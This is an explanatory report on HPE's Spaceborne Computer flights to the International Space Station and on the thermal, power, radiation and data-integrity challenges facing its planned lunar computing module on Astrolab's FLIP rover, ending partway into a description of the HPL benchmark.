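HPE has launched computers to the International Space Station three times, in 2017, 2021 and 2024. Spaceborne Computer-1 was an endurance test of ordinary servers. Spaceborne Computer-2, which flew twice, mainly ran other people's experiments. These missions are good evidence that unhardened computers can work correctly in low orbit for many months, but it is less clear how much of that applies to a fanless module on the Moon.

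### Two servers in orbit and two in Wisconsin

HPE's Mark Fernandez recalls in Tech Briefs' *Cutting-Edge Computing Goes Spaceborne* that the longest anyone had publicly predicted Spaceborne Computer-1 would last was four days. Radiation can flip bits in a computer's memory or destroy its circuits, and HPE had not modified the hardware to prevent this. Engineers normally use radiation-hardened computers in space, but hardening takes so long that the machines are usually several generations out of date. Rupak Biswas of NASA's Ames Research Center proposed flying a current processor instead and handling errors in software. Fernandez says in *Spaceborne Computer Team, Overview & Update*, a slide deck from the first mission, that a hardened flight computer with one or two processor cores costs about $200,000. HPE's machine had 32 cores and cost far less.

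HPE took standard Apollo 40 servers from the factory floor, sent two to the station and kept two identical ones in Wisconsin as controls, as IT Pro's *HPE launches two servers into space* describes. The team could then compare the answers and calculation times from orbit with those from Earth. It ran one of the flight servers as fast as possible and the other as slowly as possible to find out whether speed affected the number of errors.

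The 56-kilogram package launched on August 14, 2017, and sat in a cold, docked cargo capsule for a month before astronaut Mark Vande Hei installed it. It soon reached 1.1 trillion calculations per second on Linpack, the benchmark used to rank the world's supercomputers.

Accounts disagree about how long the mission lasted. *Supercomputing in Space* (Smith, 2019) gives 615 days and more than 8,900 orbits, while *On the Edge of the Edge* (Smith, 2021) gives 657 days. *Storage in Space Enables and Accelerates Edge of the Edge Computing* (Fernandez, 2023) counts 9,562 orbits and 53,936 completed runs. Different end dates explain most of the disagreement. About 657 days passed between launch and splashdown on June 3, 2019, and about 615 between launch and April 22, when HPE shut the machine down. The computer was in its rack and available for work for only about 585 days. The station circles the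 Earth about 15.5 times a day, so 9,562 orbits take about 617 days, and that count apparently includes the month the computer spent in storage.

Fernandez lists all 53,936 runs as successful, and Smith reports that the computer never gave a wrong answer. If the runs were independent, the true error rate was very probably below one in 18,000 runs. Most of the runs were benchmarks, but during a six-month extension a team at NASA's Langley Research Center used the computer to run software it was developing for Mars landings. The code ran more than 2,000 times without a bit error, according to Smith, and faster than on the team's own computers.

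The servers in orbit had more correctable errors than their twins. A correctable error is one that the machine detects and repairs, typically a flipped bit in memory, and HPE thinks radiation was the likely cause. The team expected the slow server to have fewer errors, but the two had about the same number. That makes sense if most of the errors arose in memory, which is exposed to radiation for the same time at any speed. Because the slow server finished fewer calculations, it had more errors per calculation. With only one server at each speed, the test could have missed a modest difference, but it gives HPE little reason to run the lunar module slowly to avoid flipped bits, though heat and power may still be good reasons to do so.

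### What broke on the first flight

Nine of the 20 solid-state drives failed, but the servers held redundant copies and lost no data. Assuming a steady failure rate over the 585 days, about 31% of the drives would fail each year, compared with roughly 1% in data centers on Earth. In The Register's *HPE's Eng Lim Goh on spaceborne computers, NASA medals* (2019), Goh, who led the experiment for HPE, said he suspected the drives' controllers rather than the memory chips, because some of the drives worked again after a reboot. He also said that one of the four power supplies had failed. A second supply kept that server running.

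HPE also found that the machine's internal wiring had drifted into the cooling fans in weightlessness. The fans wore down the wiring and produced dust, which the filters caught (HPE, 2024). The wear could eventually have caused a failure, according to Fortune (2021). HPE fastened the wires in the next machine.

The station caused most of the interruptions. Goh counted four reboots in 1.6 years, all caused by the station. They may be the four anomalies in Fernandez's slides. Two of those involved a smoke detector, one was the replacement of an inverter (which converted the station's direct current for the servers), and one happened when an astronaut's knee hit the emergency power switch. HPE's software brought the machine back up each time the power returned.

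The radio link was also unreliable. A March 22, 2018 log in the same slides shows six losses of signal in about five hours, each lasting between one and 16 minutes. The computer had to keep working on its own during such gaps, as the lunar module will have to.

### Spaceborne Computer-2

HPE launched the second machine on February 20, 2021, and planned to keep it on the station for two to three years. HPE promised twice the speed of the first computer and added graphics chips for AI (*Hewlett Packard Enterprise accelerates space exploration*, 2021). The machine combined the Edgeline EL4000, a server HPE sells for harsh places such as oil refineries, with the ProLiant DL360, a common data-center server. The graphics chips were Nvidia T4s, according to slides from NASA's JPL. The T4 is a data-center chip that draws up to 70 watts.

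By April 2022, researchers had completed 24 experiments. insideHPC (2022) describes several of them. Cornell University tested software that simulates the 3D printing of metal parts and predicts where they will deform or fail. The Finnish company Cumucore ran the core of a 5G network, and JPL tried neural networks that pick out floods and damaged buildings in radar images. In HPE's failover test, the system recovered from a simulated failure in less than 30 seconds.

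The glove inspection is the best-known experiment. Spacewalks can cut or wear down an astronaut's gloves, so the crew photographs them for engineers on Earth, who need days to examine the pictures. NASA and Microsoft built an AI model that checked the photos on the station and marked possible damage for the engineers to review. This took less than 45 seconds, according to Fernandez. KIOXIA's *How SSDs Enable Experiments in Space on the ISS* gives 45 seconds as the time to transfer the results, which is probably a mix-up. The experiment succeeded as a test of speed, but neither account gives the number of damaged gloves that the model missed, which is needed to judge whether it is useful.

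Besides the life-sciences example of 2.8 gigabytes, Fernandez lists four other cases in which work on the station reduced the amount of data to transmit:

| Task | Original data | Original transmission time | Data sent instead | New transmission time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences, several processing steps | 22 GB | Days to weeks | 235 KB | About 11 seconds |
| AI quality inspection of images | 899 MB | About a day | 5 KB | Under 1 second |
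| AI feature extraction from 299 photos | 5.5 GB | About 6 hours | 100 MB | About 7 minutes |
| Software update, sent up to the station | 5 GB | 383 minutes | 50 KB | About 2 seconds |

The original transfer times imply very different link speeds, from about 80 kilobits per second for the inspection images to about two megabits per second for the photos. As in the 2.8-gigabyte example, the time saved depends on each experiment's share of the link, so the reduction in data is the better measure. The reduction was smallest for the 299 photos, at 98%, presumably because the output still included images. On the Moon, it will probably be closer to that figure whenever scientists want images rather than just the results of an analysis.

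The software update may be the most useful result for the Moon. HPE updated a five-gigabyte container by sending a 50-kilobyte patch instead of a whole new copy. HPE will also use containers on the lunar rover and will have little time on the link, so a small patch could be the only way to fix a faulty program.

JPL also used Spaceborne Computer-2 as a host for much smaller processors: the Snapdragon 855, a smartphone chip, and Intel's Myriad X, a low-power chip for image processing. Emily Dunkel and colleagues ran neural networks on them several times and used memory checkers to look for radiation effects. Neither chip is radiation-hardened, but the team found no memory errors and no difference between the results on the station and on the ground. Both chips are probably closer in size and power to the lunar module's chips than HPE's servers are. The results also come from NASA rather than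 the manufacturer.

### The refitted machine of 2024

After returning to Earth, Spaceborne Computer-2 flew again on January 30, 2024. HPE had updated its operating system and security software and fitted it with 16 flash drives from Kioxia, which together hold about 135 terabytes. Before the upgrade, researchers had to keep their data sets under two terabytes, according to HPE. The extra storage was meant to test how well data can be stored and recovered on long missions, according to the ISS National Lab (2024), which sponsored the flight.

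Some sources call this machine Spaceborne Computer-3 because it was the third to launch. HPE apparently kept the name Spaceborne Computer-2 because the server models were the same as in 2021. HPE added the number to the first machine's name, Spaceborne Computer-1, only after there was a second one.

The new drives have done much better than those of 2017. Kioxia reported in October 2025, some 20 months after the launch, that none had had problems. If each drive had still had a 45% chance of failing over that time, the chance of all 16 surviving would be less than one in 10,000, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The true risk could still be as high as about 17% (the 95% upper bound), and two of the drives are spares that sit idle until another fails. Kioxia is also reporting on its own product. Still, the result is encouraging for the lunar module, which also uses Kioxia drives.

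### Language models on the station

HPE dates the first language model on the station to August 1, 2024. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton built it in eight weeks and ran it on Spaceborne Computer-2. The model worked only with text and used retrieval-augmented generation to consult stored documents. Booz Allen reported that its team repeated the experiment four times with new queries and got "repeatable responses". That is evidence that the software ran reliably, but it doesn't show that the answers were correct. Booz Allen gave no figures for accuracy or speed.

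Space Llama followed in April 2025. Booz Allen and Meta, which develops the Llama models, adapted Llama 3.2 to answer astronauts' questions about repairs and equipment from technical documents, including their images. An astronaut would ask in plain English and get a short answer with sources, instead of searching manuals or waiting for instructions from the ground. Space Llama presumably had at least 11 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, because that is the size of the smallest Llama 3.2 model that can process images.

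The companies tested Space Llama on April 24, 2025, and described it as "fully functional", as Reim reports in *Booz Allen, Meta Test ‘Space Llama’ AI System On Space Station*. They rated it at level 8 of 9 on NASA's technology readiness scale, which means that the finished system has passed its tests. Booz Allen still describes level 9, which requires that a system has worked successfully in real operations, as a goal, so the crew apparently did not yet rely on Space Llama for actual repairs.

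Meta published one speed figure, in an announcement reprinted in Pipeline's *Space Llama*. Meta said the team used Nvidia's software for graphics chips to cut the time for "AI tasks" from minutes to just over a second. The figure is hard to interpret because Meta didn't define the tasks, and a one-sentence answer takes far less time to generate than a page.

Booz Allen's claims about accuracy go much further. *How Booz Allen Is Making Generative AI Work in Space* says that fine-tuning improved the model's trustworthiness by 30% and "eliminated all false responses and hallucinations". It also promises that Space Llama "will never hallucinate", which is best read as advertising, since no finite test could establish it. Even a hundred correct answers in a row would be compatible with an error rate of 3%, and Booz Allen doesn't say how many questions it asked or how it scored the answers.

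The practical need was also smaller than the announcements suggest. Social Media Today points out that astronauts have had internet access on the station since 2010, although Meta gave the lack of it as one reason for the project. A local model would still help when the connection drops out.

Language models have since run on uncrewed satellites. *SpaceMoE* (2026), a paper on AI in orbit, lists a September 2024 test by the Chinese company Guoxing Aerospace, which it calls the first, although HPE's date is a month earlier. It also lists Starcloud-1, a satellite launched in November 2025 with an Nvidia H100, a powerful data-center chip. Starcloud-1 reportedly ran Google's Gemma model and trained a small language model. Running a language model in space without a crew is therefore no longer unusual, and HPE's lunar experiment will be new because of its location.

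### What carries over to the Moon

HPE's experience with interruptions should be the most useful on the Moon. The station's power supply was plentiful but not especially steady, and Spaceborne Computer-1 recovered from every outage without losing data. FLIP's module will also have to survive power cuts, as well as long radio silences.

The radiation results from the station apply only partly to the Moon. The Earth's magnetic field deflects many of the charged particles that would otherwise hit the station, and Goh called its orbit "somewhat protected", although Spaceborne Computer-1 did pass 6,879 times through the South Atlantic Anomaly, a region where the Earth's radiation belts dip low and disrupt electronics. The Moon has no global magnetic field, and the rover has no station hull around it. But the mission lasts only two weeks, about one fortieth of the time that Spaceborne Computer-1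 operated, so parts would have to fail about 40 times as fast for the module to suffer as much total damage. A large solar storm could change this calculation by delivering a lot of radiation within hours.

At the drive failure rate of 2017 to 2019, each of the module's two mirrored drives would have about a 1.4% chance of failing in two weeks. If the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be about one in 5,000. They might not be independent, since one storm or one overheated housing could affect both drives.

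Access for repair and inspection is a bigger difference. Astronauts installed the computers on the station, and HPE could bring a machine back to Earth, find worn wires and fix the design for the next flight. Nobody can open the module on the Moon, and it probably won't come back for inspection, so HPE may never find out why if it stops responding.

The results from the station apply least to cooling on the Moon. On the station, fans moved air through the servers, and the station's water loop carried the heat away. The lunar module can shed heat only through its housing and a radiator. It is also a new design, with about a fiftieth of the mass of Spaceborne Computer-1. HPE's three flights to the station did not test that arrangement.

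The closest precedent is a computer that HPE didn't build, mounted on the outside of the station with a passive heat pipe and no fans. In *ASTREA*, Mousist (2025) used it to test whether a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, could help control the computer's temperature. A separate program turned the processor cores up and down to keep them below a temperature limit, and the language model advised it on how much to experiment with new settings. The advice didn't help at first. In early trials the model sometimes took about ten minutes to reply, which was too slow in orbit because the station passes between sunlight and shadow about every 45 minutes. When Mousist timed the advice to match the length of an orbit, the system exceeded the temperature limit less often than it did without the language model.

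Mousist's computer had no graphics chip, and 15 of its 16 processor cores were deliberately kept under heavy load, which probably explains much of the delay. HPE's module should respond faster. The Sun moves much more slowly across the lunar sky, so the module will have more time to adjust to temperature changes, but it will have to withstand the same conditions for days at a time.

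## The hardware and how it is meant to survive

Spaceborne Computer-4's module has no moving parts. It draws power from Astrolab's rover and passes its heat back to the rover, so its survival depends on Astrolab's engineering as much as on HPE's.

### Inside the case

HardverFokusz.hu reports that the case is aluminum. The reported mass of 1.2 kilograms and volume of 0.8 litres give a density of about 1.5 kilograms per litre, a little more than half that of solid aluminum. That is plausible for a thick metal case with circuit boards and some empty space inside. Follett gives the size as roughly 10 by 4 inches (25 by 10 centimetres), three centimetres narrower than the ServerNews figure. He may have been rounding, or the ServerNews figure may include the edges that HPE bolts to the rover.

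Follett says in HPE's podcast that the case holds two circuit cards. HPE separated them, rebuilt them and changed their wiring, partly to spread the heat, which stacked cards would trap. Leong calls the graphics hardware "bespoke", which probably refers to this rebuilding rather than to a new graphics chip, because designing a chip would cost many millions of dollars and nobody would do that for one small module.

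HPE builds some of the world's largest supercomputers, so the headline of Cawley (2026), *HPE is sending its most powerful AI compute platforms to the Moon*, can't be literally true. In HPE's *The new frontier is supercomputing in space*, an earlier podcast episode, Follett more modestly calls the module the highest-performing computer ever on the lunar surface, but adds that "there's only so much you can do" at this size. HPE hopes to put larger servers on Astrolab's later rovers.

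The drives belong to Kioxia's BG series, and ServeTheHome shows a BG6. They are M.2 drives, bare circuit boards 22 millimetres wide. Kioxia makes the BG6 in lengths of 30 and 80 millimetres, and HPE probably chose the shorter one because the storage had to be as light as possible. BG drives have no working memory of their own, so they use some of the computer's memory to keep track of where data is stored. This saves weight and removes one chip that radiation could upset, but an error in the computer's memory could also affect the drives.

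HPE gives the capacity as one terabyte, and ServerNews reports two drives with identical contents. HPE hasn't said whether one terabyte is the size of each drive or the total for both. If it is the total, the mirrored drives have room for only 500 gigabytes of data. Kioxia says that it sent a batch of drives to the testing team and that the BG drives passed. ServeTheHome doesn't describe the tests, so it's unclear whether they included radiation.

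Besides the chip models, speed and power draw, HPE has not published the amount of working memory, the module's temperature limits or any radiation test results. It also hasn't said whether the memory corrects errors. Error-correcting memory typically stores eight extra bits with every 64 bits of data, which lets it repair one flipped bit and detect two. The servers on the station had it, but many small low-power computers don't.

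### Cooling without air

The Moon has practically no air, so a fan can't cool the module by blowing air over hot metal, as it does in a desktop computer. The module can lose heat only by conduction, through solid parts that touch, and by radiation, as infrared light.

Heat from the processor and graphics chip passes into the case. HPE bolts the case to a plate inside FLIP, and the plate carries the heat to the rover's radiator, which releases it into space. Follett calls the plate a "convection plate", but convection needs a gas or liquid, so he must mean conduction. ServeTheHome describes a radiator that attaches to the module itself and shows a picture of it from a Kioxia slide. This may be the same plate or an additional part.

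Every joint on this path makes the chips hotter. Two bolted metal surfaces touch only at small high spots, and in a vacuum there is no air to carry heat across the gaps. Engineers therefore usually put a soft, heat-conducting material between them. If the whole path adds two degrees per watt, the chips in a module that produces 20 watts of heat will be 40 degrees hotter than the radiator. If a joint came loose during launch and doubled the path's thermal resistance, the difference would be 80 degrees.

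The radiator's size follows from the Stefan-Boltzmann law:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the heat the radiator gives off in watts, A is its area in square metres and T is its temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). The emissivity, ε, measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, which has an emissivity of 1. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power.

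A radiator with an assumed emissivity of 0.85 and temperature of 300 kelvins (27 °C) gives off 0.85 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴, or about 390 watts per square metre. If the module produces 20 watts, it needs 20 / 390, or about 0.051 square metres of radiator, which is a square about 23 centimetres on a side. One large face of the module has an area of only 0.033 square metres and could shed about 13 watts, which is a good reason to use the rover's radiator.

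Because of the fourth power, a hotter radiator can be much smaller:

| Heat to remove | Area needed at 27 °C | Area needed at 77 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 watts | 0.026 m² | 0.014 m² |
| 20 watts | 0.051 m² | 0.028 m² |
| 40 watts | 0.102 m² | 0.055 m² |

But with chips 40 degrees hotter than the radiator, a radiator at 77 °C means chips at 117 °C, and most commercial processors slow down or shut off at around 100 °C.

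### Sunlight and dust

These areas are for a radiator that faces only dark space. Sunlight near the Moon delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre. A clean white radiator might absorb 20% of that, or 272 watts per square metre, which it would have to shed along with the computer's heat.

Lunar dust makes this worse because it is dark. It is also sharp-edged and clings to surfaces. The Apollo rovers' batteries ran hot because of dust on their radiators, even though the astronauts brushed it off, and FLIP has nobody to do that. Soil on a radiator also helped end Lunokhod 2's mission.

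The next table shows the temperature at which a 0.051-square-metre radiator would settle. The calculation leaves out heat from the ground and uses an absorption of 50% of sunlight for a dusty surface.

| Situation | Computer's heat | Radiator temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Facing cold space | 20 watts | 27 °C |
| Clean, pointing straight up, Sun 6.5° above the horizon | 20 watts | 33 °C |
| Dusty, pointing straight up, same Sun | 20 watts | 41 °C |
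| Clean, facing the Sun | 20 watts | 69 °C |
| Dusty, facing the Sun | 20 watts | 113 °C |
| Dusty, facing the Sun, computer off | 0 watts | 72 °C |

The low polar Sun is a big advantage for a radiator that points upward. At about 85° south, where Mons Mouton lies, the Sun never rises more than about 6.5° above a level horizon, so a horizontal surface gets at most about 11% of full sunlight. A radiator on the rover's side could get nearly full sunlight whenever FLIP turned that side to the Sun. Astrolab doesn't appear to have published the radiator's location or size. The radiator also has to cool the rest of the rover, so HPE may have to schedule its heaviest calculations around the driving.

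### Power from the rover

FLIP's solar panel powers the module and charges the rover's batteries, which take over when the panel is in shade. In full sunlight, solar cells that convert 30% of the light produce about 408 watts per square metre, so the computer's 20-watt load would need only about 0.05 square metres of panel, the same area as its radiator.

The panel has to face the Sun to produce that much. If it lay flat under a polar Sun, it would collect only about a ninth of the light. FLIP can turn its panel in several directions, according to Follett, so the panel can stand nearly upright and follow the Sun along the horizon.

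Shade is harder to avoid. With the Sun 6.5° above the horizon, a one-metre boulder casts a shadow almost nine metres long. A ridge eight kilometres away that rises one kilometre above the rover would block the Sun while the Sun passed behind it. FLIP could therefore lose sunlight even during the lunar day, and its drivers will have to plan around the shadows.

The batteries could keep the computer running through a short shadow. Over 14 days of darkness, a 20-watt computer would use 6.7 kilowatt-hours. Storing that much energy would take about 34 kilograms of lithium-ion battery at 200 watt-hours per kilogram, or 28 times the module's mass, so Astrolab would almost certainly switch the experiments off and save the charge for the rover's heaters and radio.

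### Cold

Temperatures near the landing site range from about 80 °C in sunlight to minus 200 °C in shade, according to *Astrolab's FLIP rover to run first large language models on the moon*. A radiator large enough to cool the working computer keeps losing heat after the computer shuts down. Holding the 0.051-square-metre radiator at 0 °C in the dark would take nearly 14 watts, or about 4.6 kilowatt-hours over 14 days. A heat switch, which breaks the thermal connection to the radiator when the electronics get cold, can reduce this loss, but Astrolab hasn't said whether FLIP has one.

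Astrolab's alternative would be to let the module go cold. If 1.2 kilograms of aluminum at 27 °C were attached only to that radiator, it would reach minus 40 °C in about an hour and 45 minutes. Inside a 480-kilogram rover it would cool much more slowly, but it would have 14 days to do so. Manufacturers typically specify consumer drives for operation down to 0 °C and storage down to minus 40 °C. Far below that, the chips, solder and circuit boards shrink by different amounts, which can crack the joints between them. Charging a lithium-ion battery below freezing can also permanently damage it.

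A module that freezes might still work afterward. Japan's SLIM lander restarted after three lunar nights in 2024, although its engineers hadn't designed it to survive even one.

### Three kinds of radiation damage

Radiation affects electronics in three main ways:

- **Bit flips.** A particle leaves a trail of electric charge in a chip and changes a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. The chip is undamaged, but the data or program may now be wrong.
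- **Latch-up.** A particle opens an unintended path for current between a chip's power supply and ground. The path stays open until someone cuts the power, and the current can destroy the chip within a fraction of a second.
- **Cumulative damage.** Radiation gradually leaves trapped charge in a chip's insulating layers and knocks atoms out of place in the silicon. The chip leaks more current, slows down and eventually stops working.

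A single particle can cause a bit flip or latch-up, so both are called single-event effects. Cumulative damage depends on the total dose. Engineers use grays (joules per kilogram) to measure the energy a material absorbs, and a separate measure, which NASA lists as displacement damage dose, for the atoms knocked out of place.

China's Chang'e-4 lander touched down on the far side of the Moon in January 2019 and measured the radiation dose there in detail for the first time. *First measurements of the radiation dose on the lunar surface* (Zhang, Wimmer-Schweingruber and colleagues, 2020) reports that silicon inside the lander absorbed about 13.2 micrograys (millionths of a gray) per hour. That adds up to about 0.116 grays over a year, or 0.0044 grays over two weeks.

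Many ordinary chips tolerate 50 grays or more, although some types fail earlier. At the dose rate Chang'e-4 measured, a chip would take about 430 years to absorb 50 grays. Even a chip that failed at 10 grays would last about 86 years. Cumulative damage from normal background radiation is therefore not a serious threat to a two-week mission, or even to one lasting several years.

Single particles are a bigger concern. Roughly one cosmic-ray particle per second passes through each square centimetre of a flat surface on the Moon, or about 1.2 million in two weeks. Nearly all are hydrogen or helium nuclei, which usually deposit too little charge to disturb a chip. About 1%, or some 12,000 per square centimetre in two weeks, are heavier nuclei such as carbon and iron, any of which could flip a bit or cause latch-up if it hit a sensitive spot. How often this happens depends on the chip's design,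 and engineers normally measure it by putting the chip in a particle accelerator's beam. Without the names of HPE's chips, nobody outside the project can estimate the rate.

More aluminum wouldn't help much against cosmic rays. About four millimetres of it stops a proton with an energy of 30 million electronvolts, but a proton with a billion electronvolts, a common energy for cosmic rays, can get through more than a metre.

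According to the summary of MIT Technology Review's report, cosmic radiation at the site is nearly three times the level inside the space station. That is consistent with the Chang'e-4 results, which give a ratio of about 2.6 for cosmic rays. But that ratio compares doses weighted by their harm to people, so the module won't necessarily have three times as many bit flips as a computer on the station.

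### Solar storms

The Chang'e-4 figures come from a quiet period. In a solar storm, the Sun can send out large numbers of protons for hours or days. One of the most intense storms of the space age came in August 1972, between Apollo 16 and Apollo 17. Behind a few millimetres of aluminum, such a storm could deliver about 10 grays, the same dose as 86 years of normal background radiation. Most ordinary chips would survive that dose, but fragile ones might not. The protons would also cause far more bit flips than usual and raise the risk of latch-up.

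A storm that bad is unlikely during the mission. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration expects about three storms per 11-year solar cycle at the second-highest level of its five-step scale, and fewer than one at the highest, so the chance of either in a given two weeks is about 1%. The chance may be somewhat higher in early 2027, because that is little more than two years after the Sun's last peak of activity, and the 1972 storm came almost four years after a peak.

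HPE could protect the module from latch-up during a solar storm by switching it off, since an unpowered chip has no current to destroy it. The protons can arrive less than an hour after the eruption on the Sun, and HPE may not have a slot on the rover's radio link in that time. Ideally, Astrolab's mission control would send the shutdown command, or the module would shut itself down when it detected a sudden rise in memory errors.

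### Software hardening step by step

HPE got the Spaceborne project and the idea of software hardening when it bought the computer maker SGI. Eng Lim Goh told eWeek's *HPE, NASA to Send New Supercomputer Aboard SpaceX* that the team had been working on computers for use on Earth that could "take care of themselves", and then proposed the method to NASA. Fernandez told IT Pro before the first flight that traditional hardening focuses on the silicon, whereas his team looked at the problem "at the macro-level" and would monitor how the whole machine behaved instead of trying to protect every transistor.

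In outline, the method works like this:

1. **Monitor.** A program regularly reads the machine's temperatures, voltages and currents, and counts the errors that the memory and drives have corrected.
2. **Compare with limits.** The program checks each reading against a range that engineers set in advance.
3. **Slow down.** If a reading leaves the range, the program lowers the speed of the chips so that they use less power and produce less heat.
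4. **Idle.** If that isn't enough, the program saves the results so far and stops the calculations, but keeps the machine on.
5. **Power off.** As a last resort, the machine shuts down. After a restart, it checks itself and resumes from the last saved point.

Running a chip at a lower speed and voltage can save a lot of power because its active power consumption is proportional to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage. Half the speed at 80% of the voltage takes 0.5 × 0.8², or 32%, of the power. The 20-watt computer would then produce 6.4 watts of heat. In the worst case in the table above, where the radiator is dusty and faces the Sun, this would cool the radiator from 113 °C to 86 °C. Switching the computer off would cool the radiator to 72 °C. Only turning the rover could cool it further, because the remaining heat comes from the Sun.

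Follett describes the philosophy as one in which a machine may fail but "recovers gracefully with no data loss". NASA's traditional approach is to prevent the failure. HPE's approach suits the experiments on FLIP, because the module works in batches and can repeat a run that goes wrong. Still, the software can't handle every fault:

| Fault | What the software can do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
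| Gradual overheating | Slow the chips or switch them off | It can't cool a radiator that the Sun is heating |
| Bit flip that the memory corrects | Count the corrections and pause if they become frequent | It needs error-correcting memory |
| Bit flip that the memory misses | Run the calculation again and compare the answers | A single run may look normal and be wrong |
| Frozen processor | Nothing, because the software has stopped as well | A separate circuit has to restart the machine |
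| Latch-up | Cut the power if a sensor shows too much current | The chip may burn out before the program reads the sensor |
| Cumulative damage | Record the slow rise in current or errors | It can't repair the chip |

An undetected wrong answer is probably the most awkward of these faults for HPE, because the module's purpose is to produce results. Running every job twice would catch most such errors but double the time and energy. Mixing in problems with known answers would use less of both, but wouldn't catch errors in the other jobs. A flipped bit in a language model's stored numbers could be especially hard to notice. Most such flips hardly change the output, but a few can turn it into nonsense or, worse, a plausible mistake. Before each run, HPE could check the model file against a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents.

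Latch-up needs protection in hardware. A current limiter on the power line can cut the supply within milliseconds, much faster than a program that checks its sensors once a second. HPE hasn't said whether the module has a limiter. FLIP may well have its own limiters for the payloads, because a short circuit in one payload could otherwise drain power from the whole rover.

### Mirrored drives

Mirroring protects against the loss of one drive. The computer writes everything to both drives, and if one stops responding or reports that it can't read a block of data, the computer uses the copy on the other. This was the most common kind of failure HPE saw on its first flight.

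Mirroring does much less to protect against wrong data. If a bit flips in the computer's memory before the data reach the drives, both drives store the same error. A faulty program that deletes a file deletes both copies. If the copies differ and neither drive reports an error, the computer can detect the mismatch but can't determine which copy is right. Checksums can show which one is right, and some file systems store them automatically. HPE hasn't said which file system it uses.

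The drives also have their own error correction. Flash memory stores data as small amounts of charge, which leak over time and can be disturbed by radiation, so every modern drive stores extra bits to repair a limited number of errors in each block. Two weeks of background radiation should leave few errors to fix. The drive's controller is more likely to fail than the flash memory, because it is a processor and can freeze or latch up.

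### Radiation-hardened processors

A radiation-hardened chip deals with these problems in the silicon. Its designers may add an insulating layer that blocks the path for latch-up, store each important bit three times and take a majority vote, or use larger transistors that need more charge to flip. Manufacturers often rate these chips for 1,000 grays or more, a dose that would take more than 8,000 years to accumulate on the Moon.

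Hardening makes processors slower. NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars uses the RAD750, a hardened processor with one core and a top speed of about 200 megahertz. A newer one, the GR740, has four cores at 250 megahertz. Its maker, Frontgrade (2022), announced that the chip was on its way to the Moon in the Rashid rover, a ten-kilogram vehicle from the United Arab Emirates with a planned life of one lunar day, like FLIP. The lander crashed in April 2023, so Rashid's GR740 never operated on the surface.

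Either chip could run a rover's basic control software, but neither has a graphics processor, and a language model of useful size would run very slowly on them. HPE therefore has little choice but to use commercial parts for the AI experiments it has announced. Commercial parts also suit this mission because a hardened chip's tolerance for accumulated radiation is of almost no use over two weeks. If the module fails, HPE loses an experiment, but Astrolab can still drive the rover. A computer that steered the rover would need stronger protection.

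### The phone chip on Mars

NASA made a similar choice for Ingenuity, the small helicopter it sent to Mars with Perseverance. Ingenuity's main processor was a Snapdragon 801, a smartphone chip with four cores running at about 2.3 gigahertz. It processed images from a downward-facing camera to track the helicopter's movement in flight. NASA planned up to five flights in 30 days, but Ingenuity made 72 between April 2021 and January 2024. Its flights ended because of damage to its rotor blades, not a processor failure.

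NASA's Curiosity rover has measured about 0.21 milligrays (thousandths of a gray) per day on the Martian surface, about two thirds of the rate Chang'e-4 found on the Moon. Ingenuity was on Mars for nearly three years, so its phone chip absorbed roughly 0.22 grays, or 50 times what FLIP's computer would absorb in two weeks. This is good evidence that a modern commercial chip can tolerate the dose. It is weaker evidence about latch-up, because Ingenuity was in sleep mode most of the time and flew for only about two hours, while the chips in HPE's module may be switched on for far longer.

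Ingenuity also gives some hope about the cold. In the Martian winter of 2022, its battery could no longer power the heaters all night. The team had to let the electronics cool to around minus 80 °C, but the electronics kept working. However, the shade at FLIP's landing site can be more than 100 °C colder than that.

The helicopter's phone chip worked alongside two microcontrollers of a type made for cars, which handled flight control, and a radiation-tolerant chip that monitored them and could switch from one to the other if it detected a fault. HPE's module would likewise benefit from a simple, sturdy circuit that restarts the computer when it freezes. FLIP could also restart the computer by switching the module's power off and on, if Astrolab has given the rover that ability and the rover's own electronics are still working.

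## The supercomputing benchmarks and what they can show

HPE has named two of the benchmarks it will run on the module, High Performance Linpack (HPL) and High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG). Both measure speed in calculations per second. The module should be almost as fast on the Moon as in a laboratory if its temperature and power supply are the same, so the lunar runs are mainly useful for learning how heat, dust and radiation affect it. To do this, HPE needs an identical module on Earth for comparison.

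### High Performance Linpack

HPL measures how fast a computer solves a dense system of linear equations, one in which nearly every unknown appears in every equation. The system has the form Ax = b, where A is an n × n grid of known numbers, b is a list of n known numbers and x is the list of n unknowns. The program fills A and b with random numbers, so the solution has no use beyond the test.

The method is Gaussian elimination, which many people learn at school for two or three equations:

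1. The program looks down the first column for the largest number, ignoring minus signs, and moves that row to the top. This avoids dividing by very small numbers, which would magnify rounding errors.
2. It subtracts a multiple of the top row from every row below, so that the first unknown disappears from those rows.
3. It repeats both steps on the remaining, smaller system until the last equation has only one unknown.
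4. It solves that equation and works backwards, putting each known value into the equation above.

In the system 4x + 2y = 14 and 2x + 3y = 13, subtracting half of the first equation from the second leaves 2y = 6, so y = 3. Putting that into the first equation gives x = 2.

Nearly all the work is in step 2. After the first round, the program has to update a grid of (n − 1) × (n − 1) numbers, with one multiplication and one subtraction for each. The next grid is one row and one column smaller, and so on:

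2(n − 1)² + 2(n − 2)² + … + 2 ≈ ⅔n³

For n = 10,000, that is about 670 billion operations. The grid has 100 million numbers of eight bytes each, so it needs 800 megabytes of memory. A computer that performs 100 billion operations per second, a reasonable guess for the module's low-power processor, would finish in 6.7 seconds. The score is the operation count divided by the time.

Doubling n takes four times the memory and eight times the work. The Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers by HPL score, lists n as 37,647,359 for LineShine, the top-ranked machine, which is Chinese (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026). By the same formulas, its grid took up about 11 petabytes (11 million gigabytes) and the run lasted about four and a half hours. The choice of n also affects the score, because small problems leave parts of a big machine idle. In the same data, LineShine reaches only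 half its record speed when n is about 30 million.

HPL then checks the answer. It generates the original A and b again, because the elimination has overwritten them, multiplies A by the computed x and measures how far the result is from b:

‖Ax − b‖ / (ε(‖A‖‖x‖ + ‖b‖)n) < 16

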